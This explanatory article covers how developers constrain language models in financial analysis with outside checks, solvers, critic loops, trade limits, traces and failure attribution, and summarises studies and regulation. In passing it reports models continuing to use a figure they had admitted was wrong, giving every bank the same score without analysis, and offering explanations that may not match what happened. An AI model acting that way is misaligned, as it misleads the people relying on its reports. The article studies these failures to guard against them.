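- Finding data: a model used the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG instead of Amadeus IT Group, and another answer combined earnings from 2025 with a share price from 2024.
- Interpreting data: models treated a low price relative to earnings as a bad sign, although the instructions treated it as a sign that the share might be cheap.
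- Calculating: a model gave a weighted score of 0.71 where the correct result was 0.56, and some averages of two numbers fell outside the range between them.
- Correcting mistakes: a model admitted that a company's return on equity was wrong, then went on using the wrong figure. Another gave every bank the same score of 0.85 without analysing any of them.

They do not report how often each error occurred. The errors became less frequent during the ten months, as the AI companies updated their models, but still occurred in January 2026. Gemini still earned 2.8% a month above the index with detailed instructions and no human correction. Either its errors seldom changed which companies ranked at the top and bottom, or much of the return was due to luck.

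A program can detect many of these errors without a forecast. It can recalculate a weighted score, compare the dates of two figures and look up a company by its official identifier. But it can't determine whether a share with a low price relative to earnings is a bargain or belongs to a company in trouble.

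## Giving the model narrow tasks that can be checked

A developer can use a language model without first settling whether it understands markets. The answer matters less if the system meets three conditions:

- Code, data or a person outside the model can check its output.
- The check does not rely on the same model.
- An error that gets past the check can do only limited harm.

Suppose a company that forecast revenue of $1.0bn for the year now announces, "We expect full-year revenue of between $940 million and $960 million." A $100m fund holds $2m of the company's shares. The fund's manager could give a model the announcement and ask whether to sell, or ask it only for the new figures and leave the calculation and the trade to ordinary code.

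A check helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If a model misreads one statement in 25 and such a check catches nine out of ten misreadings, one statement in 250 is misread without anyone noticing. A second copy of the model would probably catch fewer, because it would often misread the same sentences.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case. GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. A few lines of code can check a colouring, but GPT-4 was no better at judging colourings than at producing them. When it criticised and revised its own work, the results got worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. Current models are probably better at criticising answers, but two copies of one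 model still tend to make the same mistakes.

People are imperfect checkers too. Aavang, Tjalk-Bøggild and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Performance Measurement*, had three people review figures that language models had extracted from earnings calls. When reviewers checked the same case, they agreed only 69% of the time.

### How well common tasks meet the conditions

| Task | Example | Outside check | What the check leaves open |
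|---|---|---|---|
| Copying facts | What is the new revenue forecast? | Search for the quoted passage in the statement | Whether the statement is right, and what the figure covers |
| Classifying | Does the company blame weak demand or supply problems? | Labels that people gave to a sample | Every case outside the sample |
| Translating a rule into code | Write a program that reports any cut of 3% or more | Cases with known answers, a reference program or a proof | Whether the rule is any good |
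| Proposing hypotheses | What might predict a cut in a company's forecast? | A test on new data | Whether the pattern will last |
| Forecasting | Will the shares fall this month? | The outcomes of hundreds of forecasts | Whether any single forecast was sound |
| Deciding | Should the fund sell? | Limits on what the system may do | Whether selling was right |

A copying task can easily turn into a classifying task accidentally. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found that a model given a text calling a company "overvalued" reported a price-to-earnings ratio of 22, which was not in the text. A simple search of the text catches this error if the task is to copy the ratio, but it can't check a judgment of how expensive the shares are.

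Code that runs may still do the wrong thing. *MARKET-BENCH* (Srivastava, Jung and Mateega, 2025) gave 13 models descriptions of three trading strategies, asked for programs that simulate them, and compared each program's profits, losses and positions with those of a reference program. For a strategy that trades Coca-Cola shares against Pepsi shares, code from Alibaba's Qwen3 Max ran in all five rounds, but its average error was about 409 million, compared with 52 for the best model. A check for crashes alone would have passed it. In *BacktestBench*, Wang, Zhang and Jia (2026) divide similar work into smaller steps, each with an output that can be checked. One component extracts the quantities that a strategy needs, another writes a database query, which the system validates, and a third writes the simulation.

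Proposing hypotheses makes good use of a model's broad training data, because a hypothesis needs no justification before it is tested. A bad one wastes only the time it takes to reject it. In *Quant-Arena* (2026), models build trading signals from records of orders and trades in Chinese shares and revise them using limited feedback. They then submit a frozen strategy, which the researchers test on data from outside the development period. Freezing the strategy matters because anyone who keeps revising after seeing the test results will eventually find one that works by luck.

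Forecasts meet the first condition only slowly, since it takes hundreds of outcomes to judge a forecaster. A decision to sell also depends on the fund's other holdings, its taxes and how much risk its investors accept, so there is no single correct answer to check it against, even afterwards. For both tasks, most of the protection has to come from limiting the harm a mistake can do.

### Filling in fields and quoting the source

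A developer can make copying checkable by fixing the form of the answer in advance. For the revenue statement, the fields might be the company, the measure, the period, the low and high figures, the unit, and the exact sentence that contains them. *AnalysisBank* (2026) describes a system for writing financial reports that uses this design on transcripts of earnings calls. The system prompts the model for one type of information at a time, with a fixed set of fields and the shortest exact quotation that supports them. The model must omit any field it finds no evidence for and return an empty list if it finds nothing. A model that had to fill every field might invent a value.

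Ordinary code then checks the answer:

1. It searches the statement for the quoted sentence, ignoring differences in spacing.
2. It reads the numbers and units in the quotation by a fixed rule and compares them with the fields. "$940 million" must match 940,000,000.
3. It confirms that the low figure does not exceed the high one. *CAME* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting quarterly revenue, applies a similar test to companies' own forecasts and rejects those that are incomplete or in the wrong order.
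4. It retrieves the old forecast from the company's earlier statement and confirms that both forecasts cover the same measure and the same year.

The check on periods matters because a correct quotation can contain several dates. Aavang and colleagues give an example from a Boeing earnings call. In one sentence, the chief executive said that the company still expected to meet that year's free cash flow guidance and its $10bn target for 2025 and 2026. Two models attached the $10bn to the right years, but Qwen3 attached it to the current year's guidance. The number and the quotation were genuine, so only a check on the period could have found the mistake.

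A model's output can also be checked against a second source. *Fast Numbers, Slow Language* (2026) compares earnings and revenue figures that a model extracted from news articles with those of a commercial data supplier. This check works only if the supplier obtained its figures independently.

AnalysisBank calculates signals from share prices and trading volumes in code rather than with a language model, because those data already come in a table. Using a model to read a table that a program can read would only add a source of error.

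### Letting an interpreter do the calculation

As with the Tower of Hanoi, errors accumulate when a model writes out a long calculation in text. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) therefore has the model write a program, which an interpreter runs to do the calculation. *PAL*, short for program-aided language models (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), proposed much the same design at about the same time.

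For the revenue forecast, in millions of dollars, a model might write:

```
old_forecast = 1000
new_low = 940
new_high = 960
new_midpoint = (new_low + new_high) / 2
change = (new_midpoint - old_forecast) / old_forecast
```

The interpreter returns −0.05, a cut of 5%. The descriptive names help the model as well as the reader. When Chen and colleagues replaced such names with letters like a and b, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 71.6% to 60.2%.

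An interpreter calculates what the program specifies, whether or not that answers the question. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 132 and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a shop. A model working in text subtracted the returned loaves instead of adding them, and answered 62 rather than 74. If a model made the same mistake in a program and wrote 200 − 132 − 6, the interpreter would also return 62.

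Chen and colleagues examined 198 wrong answers to questions about financial reports. The model used a wrong value in 47% of them, a wrong method in 33%, and both in another 15%. The interpreter's arithmetic was presumably correct every time, so checking the values before the calculation would prevent more of these errors than a better calculator could.

*Bridging the Arithmetic Gap* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into its version, Financial-PoT. The model first lists the values it needs from a company's accounts, converts phrases such as "10 billion" into plain numbers and describes the formula in words. It then writes a program from this list rather than from the original document. Code or a person can compare the list with the accounts before any calculation. If the program crashes, or returns missing or inconsistent values, the system sends the error back to the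 model up to three times.

A program written by a model can also do damage, for instance by deleting files. Chen and colleagues therefore stopped the model's programs from loading any additional software modules. This limits harm in the same way that a limit on trades does.

The design is most useful when every question needs a different calculation. When the formula never changes, as with a forecast cut, a developer can write it once, test it and leave the model out of that step.

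### Translating a rule for a solver

Many questions in finance ask whether a set of facts satisfies a written rule. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, introduced a design for such questions with three steps:

1. The model translates the problem into a formal language. "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes blue > yellow, where each book has a position from 1 to 5.
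2. A solver, which is a program that applies the rules of logic exactly, works out the answer.
3. A fixed rule or a model turns the answer back into ordinary language.

If the solver cannot run the translation, the model receives the error message and tries again. This corrects syntax errors but not errors in meaning. If the model wrongly writes yellow > blue, the solver still runs and returns an answer to the wrong problem. Pan and colleagues therefore claim that the reasoning is faithful only if the translation is correct.

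Hall and Eiers (2026), in *FormaFin*, apply this idea to loan covenants, the financial conditions that a borrower has to meet. Suppose that the company in the example has debts of $285m and annual earnings of $100m before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Its bank allows debts of up to 3.0 times these earnings. A model translates the clause once, into

debt ≤ 3.0 × earnings

Each quarter, a solver called Z3 applies the formula to the latest figures. The ratio is 2.85, so the company complies. Its earnings could fall by 5%, to $95m, or its debts could rise by $15m, before it breached the covenant. If the weaker revenue reduces earnings by 6%, the company will breach it. These calculations don't use the model, so an analyst can review one formula instead of every answer.

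To train their models, Hall and Eiers test each formula just inside a limit, exactly on it and just outside it. For the limit of 3.0 here, the test ratios would be 2.94, 3.00 and 3.06. A formula that uses "less than 3.0" where the contract says "no more than 3.0" fails only at 3.00, so tests on borrowers well within the limit would never find the mistake.

Even careful tests can miss errors. One in eight of the formulas that gave correct answers for every set of figures in Hall and Eiers' benchmark was wrong for some other set. For example, if the limit tightens to 2.5 on 1 July but the formula makes the change on 1 August, tests dated in June and September would both pass.

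Hall and Eiers have two separately trained models translate each clause into a formula. Z3 then searches for any combination of figures, date and conditions on which the two formulas disagree. If it finds one, an analyst receives it as an example of the disagreement. If Z3 proves that there is none, the two formulas mean the same thing, and the system uses the formula without review. The formulas could still share a mistake, particularly if both models learned from the same teacher model. Hall and Eiers also compare models from different families, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

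Other systems divide the work in the same way. In *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026), a model translates Taiwanese financial regulations, and a solver finds the smallest change in the facts that would have made a penalised firm's conduct legal. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), a model writes a program and a proof that it does the same as an existing program. A trusted verifier checks the proof, which covers every possible input instead of a sample.

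### Proposing answers until the checkers accept one

In Logic-LM, the solver produces the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues have the model propose complete answers and let outside checkers, which they call critics, test them. Their design, LLM-Modulo, works as follows:

1. The model receives the problem and proposes an answer, such as a travel plan.
2. If a critic needs the plan in a special format, the model converts it.
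3. "Hard" critics test whether the plan is correct, for example whether it stays within the budget. "Soft" critics judge matters of style or preference, and these may be language models themselves.
4. A controller collects the objections and puts them into the next prompt. They may report only that the plan failed, or name one error, or list all of them.
5. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan or the attempts run out.

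People help write the rules the critics apply and clarify what the user wants. They stay out of the loop itself, partly because it would take too much of their time and partly because someone who keeps prompting a model until the plan looks right may be supplying the solution without realising it.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue for this design because they believe language models cannot plan by themselves. That claim rests on models from 2024 and earlier, but the design does not depend on it. Any plan the loop returns has passed the hard critics, whatever the model understands, and a better model finds such a plan more often. If the model never proposes a correct plan, the loop returns nothing, which a fund manager would usually prefer to a wrong figure.

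In the revenue example, a model might enter $960m as the low figure and $940m as the high one. The checker would report that the low figure exceeds the high one, and the model could correct its answer.

Each retry also gives a wrong answer another chance to slip through. If a check lets 5% of wrong answers pass, and a model gives five wrong answers that pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is

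1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

Developers therefore limit the number of attempts. *SokoBench* (2026) uses a version of LLM-Modulo for a puzzle about pushing boxes. After three failures, it stops and sends the user a message. *interwhen* (2026) allows five corrections. Its verifiers test a model's reasoning while the model is still writing. When they find an error, the system discards everything written after that point and continues from there with the verifier's feedback. If a verifier lacks information it needs, it returns "unknown".

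### From a forecast cut to a trade

After the code confirms the figures and calculates a 5% cut, a separate rule turns the cut into a trading signal. The rule might be to sell if the midpoint of a company's forecast falls by 3% or more. Researchers can test the rule on thousands of past statements. The test largely avoids look-ahead bias because neither the rule nor the copying of old figures depends on what happened later. The researchers could still choose 3% because it happened to work in the past, so they should hold back some years of data for a final test.

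The rule may be worthless. Aavang and colleagues note that a company's value can move by 40% within seconds of new information, so the shares may have fallen before the fund can sell. Investors may also have expected a larger cut, in which case the statement is good news. The checks show that the company cut its forecast by 5%, but they provide no evidence that its shares will fall further.

Fixed limits then cap the size of the trade. Suppose the fund may sell at most a quarter of a holding on one signal, which is $500,000 here, and at most $2m across all its holdings in a day. If the signal is wrong and the shares rise by 10%, the fund misses a gain of $50,000, or 0.05% of its value.

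The daily limit is necessary because errors often come in groups. If a change in the format of company statements caused false signals for 40 similar holdings in one morning, the limit on single trades would still allow sales of $20m, a fifth of the fund.

These limits have to be in code between the model and the broker that the model cannot change. Most of interwhen's checks run in parallel with the model's reasoning, but the system can hold back "write" actions, which change something in the outside world, such as an order to sell shares, until the check is complete.

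A limit on the size of a trade does not always limit the loss. A fund that sells borrowed shares has to buy them back later, and their price can rise without bound. The fund would also need a rule to close the position once the loss reaches a certain amount, and a sudden jump in the price may push the loss past that amount before the rule can take effect.

If the manager asks the model whether to sell, the answer combines the reading of the statement, the calculation, a forecast of the share price and an assumption about the fund's goals. A checker who sees only the word "sell" cannot test any of these. In Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk's study, for example, one model gave a company a score of 0.72 but could not reproduce the factors or weights behind it, and another lowered a score from 0.58 to 0.55 to reflect "uncertainty", without any method for doing so. They advise users to demand a source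 for every number, verify that the source exists and contains the number, and repeat the calculations outside the model, which already breaks the question into narrow tasks.

### Errors that the checks catch and errors that they miss

The checks on the revenue statement would catch many ordinary mistakes:

- The model reads millions as billions, so the field does not match the quotation.
- It invents a figure, so the search cannot find the quotation.
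- It copies the forecast for profit instead of revenue, so the measures differ.
- It compares a quarterly forecast with an annual one, so the periods differ.

These checks would miss errors that are already in the document. Aavang and colleagues describe an earnings release in which the transport company Lyft wrongly gave the expected improvement in its profit margin as 500 basis points, or 5 percentage points. The company's value rose by more than $3bn, then fell by about as much once executives corrected the figure on a call. A model that copied the figure from the release would have passed the quotation check, and a data supplier that had copied the same release would have confirmed it. A rule that sends unusually large changes to a person might have stopped a trade based on the figure.

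Rounding can cause a smaller error of the same kind. If the old forecast of "$1.0 billion" was rounded from $980m, the company has cut it by about 3%, not 5%.

The most serious errors come from figures that are correct but not comparable. Suppose the old forecast included $60m from a division the company has just sold, and the new one leaves it out. Without the division, the old forecast would have been $940m, so the new midpoint of $950m is an increase of about 1%. The quotation, units, period and arithmetic are all correct, so every check passes and the rule triggers a sale despite the increase.

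A model asked a broader question might read the whole statement and notice a paragraph about the sale. The manager can keep much of this advantage by adding one more narrow task, in which the model lists anything in the statement that changes what the forecast covers and quotes the passage. If the model lists anything, the case goes to an analyst. A false alarm takes the analyst a few minutes. If the model misses the sale, the fund is no worse off than before, and the $500,000 limit still applies.

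Kambhampati and colleagues also suggest having a model list the critics a task needs and a person review the list. Before a revenue forecasting system reads any financial statements, for example, a model could suggest critics that check for sold divisions, acquisitions, and changes in exchange rates or accounting rules.

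## Tracing a wrong result to the step that caused it

Suppose the fund also asks the model to list anything in a statement that changes what the revenue forecast covers. The model returns an empty list, every check passes, and the fund sells $500,000 of the shares. A week later, an analyst notices that the company had sold a division and that its forecast for the remaining business had risen by about 1%.

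An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails, but a system built on language models can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. An early mistake in such a system may have no visible effect until many steps later. To find it, the analyst needs a trace, the stored record of what happened at each step.

### What to store

For the step that listed changes in the forecast, the trace might contain these entries:

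| Item | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The exact text sent to the model: pages 1 to 3 | Shows whether the model had the information it needed |
| Source passage | A copy of the statement, with the location of any passage quoted | Lets the analyst compare the output with the original |
| Prompt and model version | Prompt 14, the model's dated version and its settings | Lets the analyst run the step again |
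| Output | An empty list | Shows what the later steps received |
| Check result | Passed: valid format, no quotations to verify | Shows which checks ran and what they covered |
| Time | 07:02:11 | Shows what information was public at that moment |

Each record also needs the number of any order it led to, so that someone can start from a trade and work backwards.

Software that sits between the system and the model can write this record automatically. Chen, Wang and colleagues built such a layer for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) and collected complete traces of 220 failed runs from three systems. A language model given the correct final answer and a complete trace to search found the faulty step in 30% of cases, compared with 19% when the trace left out the inputs to each step. Developers who save only a model's answers therefore lose much of the evidence.

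The stored input matters because the model's explanation could mislead the analyst. If the analyst asks why the list was empty, the model might reply that the sale was too small to mention, but the trace shows that the model never received the page about the sale. Like a model's other written reasoning, its explanation may not match what happened, whereas the stored output is what the next step used.

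### Replacing one output at a time

The analyst first reruns the whole process unchanged to confirm that it still ends in a sale. She then works out the correct output for each step. She replaces the stored outputs with the correct ones one at a time, rerunning only the later steps, so she knows which replacement caused any change in the decision.

| Step | Stored output | Correct output | Decision after the replacement |
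|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Code selects text for the model | Pages 1–3 | Pages 1–3 and a note on page 11 | Usually goes to an analyst |
| 2. Model copies the new forecast | $940m–$960m | Same | Sell |
| 3. Code fetches the old forecast | $1,000m | Same | Sell |
| 4. Model labels the main risk mentioned | Weak demand | Supply problems | Sell |
| 5. Model lists changes in what the forecast covers | None | Division sold | Goes to an analyst |
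| 6. Code calculates the change | −5% | Same | Sell |
| 7. Code applies the trading rule and limits | Sell $500,000 | Same | Sell |

The model gave a wrong label in step 4, but the trading rule doesn't use that label, so correcting it wouldn't change the decision. Only changing the result of step 1 or step 5 would. In step 5, the model correctly returned an empty list for the three pages it received. The fault lies in the code that left out page 11, so a better model would have led to the same trade.

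*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) sorts wrong answers to financial questions in a similar way. A wrong answer counts as a retrieval failure if the model's input lacked a necessary passage, and as a reasoning failure if the input contained everything necessary.

"Correct" must mean correct for the task the step was given. The analyst could also have stopped the sale by replacing the old forecast of $1,000m with $940m, the figure without the division. But step 3's task was to fetch the published forecast, and the code did that. The problem is in the system's design, which has no step that makes the two forecasts comparable.

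### A new check and a regression test

Given this finding, the fund could add two checks. Code can confirm that the model received every page of the statement. It can also search a data supplier's records for any business the company bought or sold between the dates of the two forecasts, and send the case to an analyst if it finds one. The second check would work even if a model had page 11 and overlooked the note. The fund should first run both checks on past statements to see how many extra cases they would send to analysts.

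The analyst then saves the case as a regression test, which developers run again whenever they change the prompt, the model or the code. It consists of the statement, the old forecast and the expected result, "hold for an analyst". She should add variants in which the company buys a division or mentions the sale in a different place. She also needs statements with a genuine 5% cut and no sale of a division. The expected result for these is to sell, so a system that sends every case to an analyst will fail.

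Some evidence suggests that such diagnoses improve later work. In *DeFA* (2026), Deng, Zheng and colleagues fed diagnoses of failed runs into a program that turns them into instructions for future tasks. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the same program ran without the diagnoses.

### When runs differ or two steps are wrong

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so a single rerun is weak evidence that a fix worked. If the model misses a note in one run out of 20, the wrong trade will probably disappear on the next run even if nobody has fixed anything. The analyst should run the original and the corrected version many times and compare how often each leads to the wrong trade.

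Suppose the system sells in all 20 runs with the original three pages, but in only two of 20 when page 11 is included. The missing page is clearly the main cause. The model's true success rate with the page is less certain, because 18 successes in 20 are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The regression test also needs repeated runs, with a minimum number of passes set beforehand. Choosing the most likely token every time usually reduces the variation, but may not remove it. If the supplier has withdrawn the model version, the analyst can no longer repeat its steps exactly and must rely on the stored outputs.

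Replacing one output at a time can miss a cause when two steps are wrong. Suppose the code in step 7 also had a bug that made it ignore the list of changes. The sale would then go through unless both the list and the code were corrected, because the faulty code would ignore a correct list and the fixed code would read an empty one. If no single replacement changes a decision that is known to be wrong, the analyst should try replacing two outputs at once. Seven steps make 21 pairs, but she needs to test only those in which both outputs were wrong.

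In other cases, correcting either of two mistakes would be enough, and which one counts as the cause depends on the definition. Suppose one model invents a fact and another, whose job is to verify it, lets it through. Deng and colleagues look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, which is the invention. Chen and colleagues blame the verification step, because the system could still have recovered until then. A developer doesn't have to choose, since both steps need fixing. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a set of failures that allows for several expert views of the cause.

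### How well language models find the faulty step

The revenue system has seven steps with clear tasks. Other systems consist of several agents, which are models with different roles and tools. The agents exchange messages in ordinary language, sometimes for a hundred steps or more. Checking each step by hand would take too long, so researchers have tested whether a language model can find the mistake.

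Many of these studies use Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 2025 in which experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step. Deng and colleagues compared eight methods on it, using three recent models. These are some of the results with GLM-5.2:

| Method | Correct agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
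| Judge one step after another | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

DeFA first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then looks for suspicious steps and follows their sources backwards and their effects forwards before picking the one that caused the failure. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. Another agent compared two rankings at step 16 but left out the film *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the system counted five films instead of six. The film was in the table, so the mistake was in step 16.

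Reading the whole log at once gets within three steps of the mistake almost as often as DeFA does. DeFA's main advantage is therefore that it finds the exact step more often, which matters less to a developer who will read the neighbouring steps anyway. It still misses the exact step in nearly half the cases.

Rerunning the system helps only a little in these studies. When Chen and colleagues let a model check its answers by rerunning the system on their 220 runs, its accuracy in identifying the agent at fault rose from 65.9% to 66.7%, and its accuracy in identifying the step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. Rerunning should be more useful in a short system with fixed tasks, where an analyst can test every step and knows what each output should have been.

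Finding the step that caused a failure is hard partly because people also disagree about it. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people marked the critical mistake in each failed run. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps, but only 0.67 for programming tasks averaging 120 steps.

### Mistakes that researchers insert

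Researchers can get more reliable labels by inserting the mistake themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 runs made this way. Each run repeats the beginning of a successful run exactly, followed by an inserted error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset keeps only the errors that turned success into failure. On 300 of these runs, DeFA found the exact step 80.3% of the time, compared with 69.7% for reading the whole log at once.

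Inserted mistakes can be easier to spot because of clues unrelated to the mistake itself. Xu and Gao, in *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), trained a simple classifier that scores each step by itself, so it can't compare a claim with earlier evidence. It still found the inserted mistake in 100% of runs from one system in Who&When Pro and 95% from another. In the first system's runs, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped right after the mistake. Models trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most nine points, so the missing reasoning does not explain DeFA's score, which involved no such training.

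The kind of mistake can also change which method scores best. In another collection, a simple classifier found 65.7% of inserted mistakes but 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5% respectively. A fund investigating its own trades has to find natural mistakes, so the lower scores on Who&When are a better guide than those on Who&When Pro.

Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, in *POIROT* (2026), inserted faults into a trading system with 12 agents. In one case, an analyst agent reported invented revenues and earnings. When a single model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, read the whole log, it identified the faulty agent in 53.9% of 102 trials. The researchers also had each of the 12 agents review the session and vote on who was at fault:

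| Procedure | Correct agent |
|---|---|
| One model reads the whole log | 54% |
| Agents review the session and vote independently | 85% |
| Agents read one another's reviews before voting | 36% |
| Agents also question one another before voting | 67% |

Accuracy collapsed because most of the reviews mentioned a harmless oddity in a data feed, which contained company results from after the simulated date. After reading this, the agents added the analyst that used the feed to their votes, and that analyst often received as many votes as the real culprit. One agent that had reported no anomalies accused two others after reading the reviews. Developers who use several models as investigators should therefore collect their verdicts separately. The 85% is somewhat inflated because the vote count uses the true number of faults, which a real investigator wouldn't know.

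### Counting the errors that pass

An investigation starts only after somebody notices a bad result. To estimate how many errors nobody has noticed, a fund can audit documents that passed the checks. In a hypothetical example, a model misreads 40 of 1,000 documents. A check catches 80% of the misread documents and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Misread | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 48 | 80 |
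| Not flagged | 8 | 912 | 920 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Reviewers who read the 80 flagged documents find an error in two out of five. If they also audit 200 of the other 920, chosen at random, they should expect to find

200 × 8 / 920 ≈ 1.7

or about two errors, which is one for every 115 documents they read. The chance that they find none at all is about

(720 / 920)⁸ ≈ 0.14

A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that the checks are working. Even if the checks had missed 12 errors, an audit of 200 documents would find none of them about 5% of the time. Reviewers would have to read about 290 documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the eight missed errors. They also couldn't easily tell if a new model version had doubled the number of missed errors to 16, because they would then expect to find three or four instead of two.

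Reviewers can find costly errors faster by first reading every document that led to a trade. There are fewer of these, and they probably include a disproportionate share of the misread documents, because a wrong figure often looks like a large change. The fund still needs a smaller random audit, since this first check would miss errors that prevented a trade. Reviewers should also work from the complete original document, because they would miss the sold division too if they saw only the three pages the model received.

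### What financial supervisors require

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other bank supervisors, replaced the 2011 document as the main US guidance for banks. It recommends testing a model before its first use, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, monitoring it afterwards and documenting the work. The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30bn in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they may act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

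A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that are not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. If a bank ran the revenue system, the guidance would cover neither the language model nor the calculation of the cut. It might cover the 3% trading rule if the bank had derived it from past returns. The supervisors plan to request information about generative AI and agents, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

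FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokerage firms, gives them more specific advice in a report that Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025) dates to 9 December 2025. The report's section on generative AI, FINRA's *GenAI*, says that existing rules, including those on supervision and recordkeeping, apply whatever technology a firm uses. It suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people review the results. These suggestions are not new rules. A firm with a trace like the one above would already have most of these records. FINRA also warns that complicated, multi-step tasks can make an agent's results hard to trace.

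The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring risk management, automatic logs and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues note. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). A fund's trading system would not necessarily count as high-risk.

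## How well systems with outside checks perform

Planning puzzles give the clearest measurements of what an outside check adds, because a short program can determine whether a plan is correct. Researchers can test a model on the same puzzles with no check, with the model checking its own answers, and with the program checking them.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

Subbarao Kambhampati's group ran the first of these comparisons with GPT-4. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) reported that GPT-4 produced worse plans when it checked them itself than when a reliable program checked them. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) then used 100 problems from each of four tasks. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring requires giving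 connected points different colours. Blocksworld asks for moves that rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with misleading words for the moves.

| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program names the first error | Program picks from 25 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% |
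| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

In the two middle columns, GPT-4 received its earlier attempts and the criticism of them, and tried again for up to 15 rounds. In the last column, it was given the original question 25 times without feedback, and the program accepted a correct answer if there was one.

Self-checking helped only in Blocksworld. In a separate test of its judgment, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and accepted 25 of 382 wrong ones. It therefore tended to discard good answers and continue until it ran out of rounds.

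Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism matters little, and that most of the gain comes from allowing many guesses and having a reliable program choose among them. Their Blocksworld results don't fit that conclusion well, because GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems when the program identified the first error, compared with 60% when the program reported only that the plan was wrong.

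Repeated guessing also has a limit. If GPT-4 had a 16% chance of colouring each graph correctly, 25 independent attempts would solve

1 − 0.84²⁵ ≈ 0.99

of them. It solved 44%, so many of the graphs were probably almost beyond its ability. For those, the program could only prevent the system from returning a wrong colouring.

### When self-checking works

In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) got much better results with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave the model the rules of the puzzle and told it to check each move in its plan by looking up the move's preconditions, checking whether they hold, and writing out the resulting state. If the model rejected the plan, it tried again, up to ten times.

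| Task | No check | Model checks itself | Outside program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Delivering packages | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Delivering packages, harder | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Finding a way through rooms | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Finding a way through rooms, harder | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

Self-checking achieved 30% to 95% of the gain from the outside program. The gain depended heavily on the instructions. In another test on Blocksworld, accuracy was 79.5% with the full instructions, 74.4% without the rules of the puzzle, and 64.0% when the researchers also removed the three steps. With only a general request to verify the plan, accuracy was 57.5%, barely above the 56.1% for first attempts.

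This helps explain why studies of self-checking disagree. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that self-correction doesn't improve reasoning when nothing external indicates which answers need revising. In a planning puzzle, however, the model can compare each move with written rules. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists other ways a second pass by the same model can find new errors: concentrating on a single claim, looking up evidence the first pass missed, comparing several conflicting answers, or following a checklist based on past failures. A model that has extracted a revenue forecast is therefore more likely to find a mistake if told to locate the year in the statement than if just asked whether the answer is right.

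Even where the two methods have similar accuracy, they give the user different information. On the puzzles with three to seven blocks, self-checking left 20.5% of the final plans wrong, and the most common error was the model approving a bad plan. With the outside program, 7.3% of the puzzles remained unsolved, and the user would know which ones.

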